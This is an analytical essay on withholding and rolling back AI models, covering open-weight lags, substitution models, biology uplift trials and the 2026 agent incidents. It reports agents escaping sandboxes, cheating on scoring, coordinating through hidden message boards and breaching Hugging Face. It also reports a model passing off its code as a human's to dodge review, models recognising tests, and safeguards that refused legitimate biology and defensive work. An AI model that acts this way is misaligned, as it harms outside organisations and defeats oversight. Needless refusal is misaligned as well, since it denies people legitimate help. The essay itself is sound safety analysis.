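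According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese trade report, developers have treated distillation as a breach of their terms of service because lawyers disagree about whether copyright covers weights. Technical defences may work better, and Anthropic described stronger ones in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives an estimate that such defences, together with tighter American rules on renting out chips, could leave Chinese models nine months behind instead of three to six, but nobody has yet measured the effect.

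The developer of a hosted model can still protect its weights after launch, but if a thief copies them, switching off the original does not take the capability away from the thief. There is little public evidence about such theft. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, lists it among the ways adversaries could obtain a model but gives no case from these years. A company may not know that its weights have been stolen, or may prefer not to announce it.

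Researchers who change jobs take what they know with them. A developer can pay people to stay, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for prices. People have moved from OpenAI to the French company Mistral, but others have moved from smaller organisations to the leading companies. The evidence is too anecdotal to show how much any of these moves sped up a rival.

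Once a launch has shown that something is possible, the developer can't hide it again. Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after Roger Bannister's running record, which others soon matched. Rivals who know that a method exists are more willing to spend money looking for it. OpenAI showed its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 four months later. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model, but not as having fully caught up. By contrast, Meta needed more than a year to match GPT-4 with an open model. A company that announces a new ability but withholds the model still shows rivals that the ability is possible.

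### How long others take

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. For each day from January 1 to May 28, the researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method favored open models, because they only had to score higher in 5% of repeated estimates to count as caught up. If the open model must actually have the higher score, the gap is six months. The true gap may be even longer, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and closed developers don't always release their best models.

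In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the cyber skills of two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. On a simulated attack against a company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older.

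AISI puts the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. That estimate understates how far behind V4-Pro was in the simulated attack, where it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time.

Newer figures are similar. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) compared the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, December 3, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind closed models with the same scores. The figures come from different tests, so they don't show whether the gap is growing.

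A general score can also mislead people about a particular danger. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2026 that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But The Decoder reported that K3 was far behind the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on offensive cyber tasks. Amodei's estimate may have been about right for the abilities he meant.

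All these lags measure how old a closed model was when an open one matched it. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model needs to know how long others will take to match it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 calls this the forward-looking gap. The two measures differ most after a sudden advance. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills when it appeared in April 2026. If open models stay six months behind the old trend, they will match Mythos Preview's cyber skills about 13 months after its release (7 + 6).

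### The arithmetic of withholding

Suppose a developer has a dangerous model and considers publishing its weights. If it waits, the public gets the ability when the developer finally publishes or when somebody else publishes an equivalent, whichever happens first:

delay gained = the shorter of the developer's hold and the time until a substitute appears

A six-month hold against a four-month lag gains four months. So does a permanent hold. A two-month hold gains two.

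This changes the tradeoff Greenblatt described. If an equally dangerous open model would appear after four months anyway, keeping this one closed forever would prevent about 33,000 deaths in total, rather than the 100,000 a year he estimated.

The average lag overstates how much delay a developer gains by withholding a model when the lag varies. If a substitute is equally likely to appear after one month or after seven, the average lag is four months, but a six-month hold delays access by either one month or six, or 3.5 months on average. But the measured lags come from a period when rivals could use the closed models and learn from them. A developer that keeps a model entirely to itself prevents distillation, so a substitute may take longer.

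### Who has to wait?

The formula treats everyone outside the company alike. Commey argues that this can be a serious mistake, because withholding a model delays only those who can't get an equivalent some other way. A state intelligence agency might be able to steal weights or distil a hosted model, but a small hospital's security team probably couldn't, so withholding might delay the hospital more than the agency.

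In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff wanted AI help with more than 17,000 records of the attack. The hosted models they tried refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so they finished the work by running GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey cautions that one incident can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders.

His model has three groups. Sophisticated adversaries look for substitutes when a developer withholds its AI model. Opportunistic adversaries mostly use whatever is public. Defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who could use the AI model for protection. For adversaries and defenders, he assumes a constant chance per year of finding a substitute. His starting values imply an average wait of about 1.05 years for sophisticated adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

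From this he derives how much an immediate release adds for each group by a given date:

ability added = usefulness of the model × chance that the group would still have no substitute

With his starting rates, 39% of sophisticated adversaries and 50% of defenders would still have no substitute after a year. If the model is equally useful to both, releasing it helps defenders more than sophisticated adversaries. It helps opportunistic attackers most, because they would have had almost no other way to get the capability. If defenders find substitutes faster than sophisticated adversaries do, or if the model is much more useful for attack, releasing it can help those adversaries more than defenders.

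Commey also considers giving the model to selected defenders before publishing it. This creates a head start only if they deploy their protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes:

chance of a head start = d ÷ (d + a) × (1 − e^(−(d + a) × w))

Here d is the rate per year at which selected defenders deploy protection, a is the rate per year at which adversaries find substitutes, and w is the length of the window in years. With his values of 2.5 for d and 0.95 for a, a one-year window succeeds about 70% of the time. If adversaries needed four months on average to find a substitute, a would be 3. A six-month window would then succeed about 43% of the time and an endless one would succeed about 45% of the time, so faster deployment would help more than a longer window.

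Commey compares policies by adding up the benefits of access, the misuse by opportunists, and a one-time loss for weights that nobody can take back, then tries 2,048 combinations of values.

| Policy | Welfare with his starting values | Share of combinations in which it is best |
|---|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then open weights | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
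| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

Higher numbers are better, but their units have no everyday meaning. In the model, removable safeguards help because they deter casual misuse, even though a skilled attacker can remove them. Controlled access is best in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest quarter. Faster substitution by adversaries favours release, but in some cases the misuse or the permanent loss is too large for any speed of substitution to justify it.

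The percentages depend on ranges Commey chose himself, so they aren't probabilities that a policy is right. When he widened the ranges, controlled access won 32.3% of combinations, almost as many as safeguarded open weights. He didn't estimate his values from data, and he warns that the published lags can't be used for this because they're based on release dates, not on how long a particular group needs to obtain and use a model. For example, Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, so many people who can download it can't run it.

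The model also assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But the substitutes in the lag figures are new open models, which become available to both groups on the same day. Withholding the earlier model then delays both groups about equally, unless one of them has another source. Commey's argument is therefore strongest for adversaries who can steal or distil a model.

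### When any one developer can release

How soon a substitute appears depends partly on whether other developers withhold their own versions. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg analysed this kind of situation in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, several people who all want what is best can each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the step's value, with some error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Because only one person needs to act, the one with the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone.

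Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models that none of them should publish, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that at least one publishes is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

With 20 developers, the chance that at least one makes a mistake is 88%, assuming they make their mistakes independently. The chance is lower if they rely on the same tests, because they will often be wrong together. But if the step is irreversible, the developers who judged correctly can't undo another developer's mistake.

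Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position share their evidence before acting, or hold back when most of the others would. A developer that finds itself alone in thinking a release is safe should treat that as a sign it may be wrong. They concede that a rule of conformity has drawbacks, because much of what people now regard as progress began with individuals who ignored their contemporaries.

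The curse can arise even among developers with good intentions. Developers also have commercial motives, and Commey notes that a company may publish weights to win users or undercut a competitor while outsiders suffer the harm from misuse. A developer may also publish because it expects somebody else to do so soon. If several developers reason this way, the release they expect will happen, even if none of them wanted it.

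### Can defenders use the months gained?

A four-month delay can still be useful if defenders use it to repair what the model could attack. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to act before the same skills become available without safeguards. Some defenders seem to be doing so. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos appeared. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that checks vulnerabilities found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. The announcement gave no figures for how quickly those people fix them.

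Finding a vulnerability protects users only once they install the fix, and the fix itself can help attackers by showing where the fault was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped. They succeeded for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Attackers can therefore use an open model that is months behind the best closed ones to exploit a flaw after its fix is published but before users receive it.

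Withholding a model won't close that gap unless software makers also deliver fixes faster. Four months may be enough for a browser that updates itself, but not for hospital equipment that someone has to update by hand, or for a new vaccine.

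## Which harms remain after the model is switched off?

If no other developer has an equivalent model, switching off a hosted model takes its abilities away from everyone. Even then, some harms would continue because they no longer depend on the model.

### A hypothetical pathogen release

Imagine that someone uses a hosted model to prepare the release of a contagious disease. The dates in this example are invented.

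| Time | Event | Effect of switching off the model at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | The attacker first asks for help | Prevents the help |
| Month 3 | The attacker has saved a complete plan | Prevents help with later problems, but the attacker keeps the plan |
| Month 6 | The attacker has the pathogen | Very little |
| Month 7 | The attacker releases it | None |
| Month 8 | Doctors notice an unusual illness | None on this outbreak |
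| Month 10 | Investigators learn that the model helped | May stop another attacker |

By about month 6, switching off the model no longer stops the attack, even though nobody is ill yet. The provider can prevent it only if it notices the attacker's requests, because evidence of harm appears too late.

After the attacker releases the pathogen, the harm also grows by itself. If the attacker infects ten people and the number of new infections doubles every week, there will be 160 new infections in the fourth week after the release and 2,560 in the eighth. Withdrawing the model in the fourth week doesn't change the eighth-week figure. Vaccines and isolation might reduce it, but they can't reverse the deaths that have already occurred.

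Almost all of this is residual harm, which a faster rollback doesn't reduce.

### Would small misuse give enough warning?

In April 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, commented on OpenAI's revised safety framework in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. He called biological, chemical and cyber misuse "relatively low-stakes", at least for models that people reach through an API, because the provider can withdraw such a model if people clearly misuse it. He also thought somebody would probably notice small-scale misuse before large-scale misuse happened.

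This argument works only if small cases come before large ones, somebody detects them, and investigators trace them to the model. The provider must then act while the more dangerous attacker still needs its help.

The argument is much stronger when there are many small cases. If investigators have a 20% chance of detecting any one case and tracing it to the model, the chance that they have caught at least one after ten cases is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

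Cybercrime fits the argument fairly well, since criminals attack many targets and most attacks are far smaller than the worst possible one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of distillation, none involved its Fable or Mythos models, so Anthropic could learn from misuse of its weaker models first. Disrupting the operations did not undo all the harm to victims. One group of extortionists stole millions of payment card records and hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers from a technology provider. Although banks can replace the cards, people can't easily change their identity numbers.

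The argument is weaker for contagious diseases. Even an attacker's first success may harm many people, because the number of victims depends mostly on how the disease spreads.

Misuse in biology is also hard to recognise. Research into how a virus becomes more infectious could help people prepare a vaccine or make a weapon, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* warns that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity. Anthropic evidently didn't want to rely on noticing misuse afterwards, so it made Fable 5 block almost all biology requests at launch, even though this also turned away legitimate biologists.

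In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform that gave scientists in unsupported countries access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days and later used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. It detected the request long before anyone could have fallen ill, but the ban had little lasting effect.

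Tracing an outbreak to a model would be harder still. Chikungunya already circulates naturally, so a deliberate release could look like an ordinary outbreak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American advisory group, thinks investigators are still not fully ready to determine who is responsible for the next biological attack, according to an event notice in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Even if investigators identified the attacker, they couldn't tell from the virus which model had helped. They would need the attacker's devices or the provider's records. In the example, a provider that deleted conversations after 30 days would have none left from the preparation by month 10.

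Stein-Perlman qualified his claim with "relatively" and "probably", and he seems to have been right about most cybercrime. All three conditions are doubtful for a contagious pathogen. How much this matters depends on whether AI models can really help someone make one.

### How much do models help with biology?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the best laboratory evidence, a randomised controlled trial by the research group Active Site. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Neither group received training in the procedures.

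The main measure was whether people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Too few people finished the trial to show that the models were useless. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* points out that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. The researchers planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

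People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the procedures. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was wide, from 0.74 times, which would mean AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain their own materials, and did the tasks separately instead of as one long project. But models have improved since 2025 and people are learning to use them better, so Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

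Bad advice from the models may explain part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) studied the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that required choosing the right materials before starting the practical work. Of the 56 people in the AI group whom the original analysis counted as having requested the right materials, only 12 (21%) finished the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But many had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right materials and the right method, so the success rate in the practical part could have been as high as 41%, although those 29 may simply have been better at laboratory work than the others.

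Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and expect that future trials could show more benefit. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also argues that inexperience is a weak defence, because the simplest kind of biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills.

No laboratory trial of 2026 models seems to have been published yet. Active Site's trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), so the models in such a trial may be out of date by the time it finishes. The AI company Reflection ran a quicker study without any laboratory work, which it describes in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The study compared how much Reflection's Beam model and Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped novices plan the reconstruction of a dangerous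 virus. Reflection concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and contained an extreme result. A study like that could easily miss a real effect. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, contrasts the small gains in the laboratory with novices' much larger gains on computer tasks. It also suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask better questions and judge the answers.

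Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (June 2026) that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". The company treats Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. It judged that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones, but found this much less clear than for earlier models.

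The strongest evidence came from an exercise in which six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease did better than all three teams with one. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. But there were only six teams, and Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work. The model also rarely produced original ideas, and it sometimes went ahead with plans after pointing out flaws in them.

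This is compatible with the 2025 trial's result, which came from testing older models on people who had barely worked in a laboratory. A model that is of little use to a novice could still save a trained team months of work.

Even large gains for novices might not raise the danger in proportion. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters would consider a human-caused outbreak twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found that AI improved novices' success fivefold. The risk presumably rises less than novices' success because an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

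The trial's low success rate somewhat supports Stein-Perlman's argument. If about 6% of novice attackers succeeded, there would be roughly 16 failures for every success, and each failure would be a chance to catch an attacker. But failed attempts don't usually make anyone ill, so the provider would have to notice them in its own records.

### Does loss of control allow a second attempt?

So far, the provider has always been able to switch the model off, even if it did so too late. Some researchers worry that an AI system could prevent people from switching it off, for example by copying itself to computers they don't control.

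Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the most pessimistic case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They expect an AI system far more capable than humans to pursue goals its developers didn't intend, and to kill everyone in the process. Engineers usually make a technology safe by studying its failures, but nobody would survive to study this one. Developers can experiment on weaker systems, but their methods must work the first time on a system able to take control. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach for repairs afterwards.

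The usual reply is that AI improves gradually, so weaker systems will fail first in smaller and more instructive ways. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a version of this reply to Yudkowsky in 2022. He agreed that people have to succeed on the first critical attempt, but he expected experiments and failures with earlier systems to teach developers a lot before then.

Both sides therefore accept that developers may get no second attempt at the critical point. They disagree about whether systems too weak to take control fail in the same ways as systems strong enough to do so. If they do, developers can correct the faults in advance. If new faults appear only once a system is able to take control, a long record of safe operation may reveal very little about them, just as a small trial usually misses a rare fault that leaks a whole database.

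Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its own staff and published examples of its failures. In one, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. This small failure was instructive because the model was evading human checks and people caught it. Incidents during training and testing have given other warnings. But Anthropic also found significant signs that Mythos 5 recognises when people are testing it, sometimes without mentioning this in its written reasoning. If the model behaves well because it recognises a test, it might not behave well elsewhere.

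The size of each advance matters too. If a new model is only slightly more capable than the last, methods that worked on the last one will probably still work. A sudden jump would leave less time to find out whether they do. A safety method that has worked on ten successive models has still worked only on models that couldn't take control, so experience can support Christiano's view but not prove it.

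A loss of control could also become irreversible well before anyone is hurt. One danger Anthropic assesses is that a model's actions could lead to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For example, a model might secretly weaken safety research at another AI company, and the catastrophe might follow years after people stopped using the model. Anthropic considers the risk of serious harm from such behaviour very low, but higher than for its models before Mythos Preview.

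Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen. Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect no clear case so far, because they think the first one could kill everyone.

### Severe, irreversible and slow harms

Switching off the model has quite different effects in the following examples.

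| Harm | What happens when the provider switches off the model |
|---|---|
| An AI agent blocks a bank's payments for a day | Payments resume, and the bank can compensate most customers |
| A chatbot reveals one patient's diagnosis to her employer | The employer still knows |
| An attacker releases a contagious pathogen made with a model's help | The outbreak continues |
| Accountants can no longer work without AI | The accounts don't get done |

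The bank's failure may affect millions of people but is mostly reversible, while the patient's loss of privacy affects one person and is permanent. Companies have most reason to act before launch when a harm is both severe and irreversible, because they can't limit it much afterwards.

Dependence on AI becomes harder to reverse over time. Suppose a country has 10,000 accountants who can work without AI, and each year 10% of them retire or lose the skill and no one replaces them. After one year 9,000 remain, and going back to accounting without AI would be a nuisance. After ten years about 3,500 remain, and training new ones might take several years. No one made an irreversible decision during that time, so a company that reviews only its launches could miss the problem.

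Switching off a model that people had depended on for ten years would make matters worse, at least at first, because they would lose the tool before they had relearned the work. It would be better to reduce its use gradually while retraining people. This is slow and expensive, but it can reverse the dependence, whereas a death or an extinction can't be reversed.

Persuasion can also do harm that is hard to undo. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the company's 2025 framework, argues that OpenAI left persuasion out because it saw the harms as "mundane and reversible", and doubts that they will stay that way. A provider can withdraw a model that spreads a false story, and newspapers can correct the story, but if the story has already decided an election, the winner will usually stay in office.

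## Can irreversible harm occur before launch?

Engineers who plan to fix problems after launch assume that a product doesn't affect the public until then. This is nearly always true of a new checkout page, since a page that only its developers can open doesn't charge customers. An unreleased chatbot used to be similar, because only its testers read what it wrote. But an AI agent can run programs, open websites and use passwords during training or testing, before the company has decided whether to release it.

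Developers have good reasons to give unreleased models tools. In reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, a model attempts tasks and the training software rewards its successes, so a model can't learn to program well without running code. Testers want to know the most a model can do, so they may switch off safeguards included in customers' versions. The company's own staff then use the model for everyday work, a stage called internal deployment.

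Before launch, OpenAI's models can already reach the internet, the staff's Slack messages and the company's source code, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). The report also lists OpenAI's reasons for strict controls at the earlier research stage: models may not have finished their safety training, nobody reviews most of their actions individually, and researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than customers do, as when 10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem.

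### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. Agents running on an unreleased research model did most of the damage, though agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to customers, took part. OpenAI had put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access. But the agents could all reach the same internal service, which supplied software packages. They left each other messages there and exploited flaws in the service to get onto the internet.

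OpenAI's incident report attributes the behaviour partly to impossible tasks and very persistent models. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198. Instead of giving up, the agents searched for answers online, and Hugging Face was a likely place to find them.

Most of the agents had already got a correct answer by cheating. They carried on because they expected the scoring software to check their method too, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The software didn't check the method, so the break-in didn't improve their scores.

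OpenAI's two accounts give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet, and around this time an OpenAI team notices |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to the test but advise that they needn't stop it |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the package service, and start to rebuild it |
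| July 7 | Testing resumes |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and create a new message board |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces a break-in |
| July 19 | An alert warns OpenAI of unusual activity in its own systems |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in |

OpenAI therefore identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and 69 days after their first message. It had contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), citing OpenAI's conference talk, reports that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

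The delay occurred despite warning signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI missed several of them or failed to act on them. One team had seen the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't grasp its significance.

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour: Wijk and Cotra from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices.

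About 1,200 agents used the message board from July 7 to 13, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). Within four hours, the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test, then spent days trying to get the scoring software to accept it. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, according to a passage quoted by Willison.

Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at those seven days. The account of the earlier warnings and the delay afterwards therefore comes mostly from OpenAI, though much of it is unflattering to the company.

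### What OpenAI could repair

OpenAI stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and started rebuilding the affected systems. It locked away the research model's weights, and on July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model and any models derived from it. Hugging Face could replace its stolen credentials. One agent had proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody adopted it.

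Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face could make the copied information secret again. The agents had run their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data into public datasets, where anyone could have saved it before the companies took it down. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

Rebuilding the software had already failed once to restore safety. When OpenAI rebuilt the package service in early July, it wiped the agents' messages and fixed the flaws it knew about. But it restarted testing with a model that had trained while the first message board existed, and agents running on that model created another within about a day. OpenAI had returned the service to a safe state, but the model kept what it had learned. Developers usually save copies of a model's weights during training, so going back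 to a copy from before May might have removed the habit, but it would also have erased everything else the model had learned since.

Stopping a run doesn't remove what its agents leave behind, either. On July 19, agents running on a different unreleased model found security keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used these to regain administrator access inside OpenAI.

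Other companies have had similar incidents. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests, in incidents going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident therefore went undisclosed for at least three months. Meta has also revealed such incidents, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

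### Pauses, monitoring and safety cases

In August, OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Besides the intrusion, it had early evidence that its next flagship model, Astra, might reach the highest danger level in its safety framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold after those two weeks. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

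OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models that use tools. Automated monitors examine a model's actions and written reasoning, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern. If a serious alert might be real, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, which is a much smaller share of OpenAI's total spending on computing.

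On September 20, soon after the new monitoring began, a model in training found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models until October 1.

During that pause, on September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power already rely on them. OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it was not claiming that its documents already met that standard. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover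 only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

By October, OpenAI was training its frontier models with saved copies of web pages instead of live internet access. It then had teams of its own agents look for ways out. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. They did find ways out of the virtual machines that isolate each agent, and hidden ways to communicate with each other. OpenAI fixed many of these faults, but this kind of search can't show that none remain. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had already reported that researchers believed better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents.

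On November 18, OpenAI combined these measures into a three-stage scheme in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in sandboxes | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for everyday work | Alignment training, classifiers and monitoring |
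| External deployment | Customers | Alignment training, classifiers and later investigation |

In this scheme, the model is first meant to reach the live internet at internal deployment, so the review before that stage has some of the importance that a launch review used to have. Staff can still discover faults that the tests missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an OpenAI model built for long tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design better tests. This is the learning by doing that Gans describes, with far fewer people exposed than in a public launch.

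OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers some danger before launch by requiring safeguards during development for models at its highest danger level, whether or not the company plans to release them.

### Are these responses fast enough?

OpenAI also built a central system called Control Room to stop research jobs, and news reports credit it with stopping a model within 35 seconds. That figure comes from OpenAI, which measures from the moment Control Room receives an instruction to stop a job until the job can make no further progress, according to the definition quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that this time excludes detecting a problem and deciding what to do, and that OpenAI has published no independent measurements.

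Control Room stops a job by cutting off the model's output to it, so it doesn't depend on the job obeying an instruction to stop. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that the servers refuse all requests if Control Room breaks down. Jobs don't stop immediately because the servers store permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to eliminate this delay.

Control Room shortens only the last part of the exposure formula, the time to roll back.

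| Case or rule | Time to notice | Time to decide and stop |
|---|---|---|
| July intrusion | 8 days | First tests the same day, last related model 10 days later |
| August rule | Alert within 30 minutes of a monitor raising a concern | 30 minutes to decide |
| September 20 run | Within 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours |
| Control Room | Not included | Up to 35 seconds after the instruction |

In September, a person began checking the alert three minutes after the monitor raised it. OpenAI had expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't, and staff were then unsure whether it should have been stopped. Control Room should fix the automatic stop, but it can't remove that uncertainty, because a person or system still has to decide whether a run should be stopped.

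In July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to controlling large parts of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. If OpenAI had met its new targets, it could have stopped them early in those 13 hours, about an hour after a monitor raised a concern. But an hour is too slow to prevent some harms. One agent uploaded a file that tricked Hugging Face into revealing credentials, and 29 minutes later those credentials were on the message board for other agents to use. Hugging Face can replace stolen credentials, so a one-hour response might still have prevented most of the lasting harm by stopping the agents before they used the credentials to copy private files.

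OpenAI claims that its current monitors would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI now knows what that kind of misbehaviour looks like, and a new kind might be harder to recognise. A model that leaves its plans out of its written reasoning would also be harder to catch. An earlier alert also helps only if people act on it, which they didn't do on June 27.

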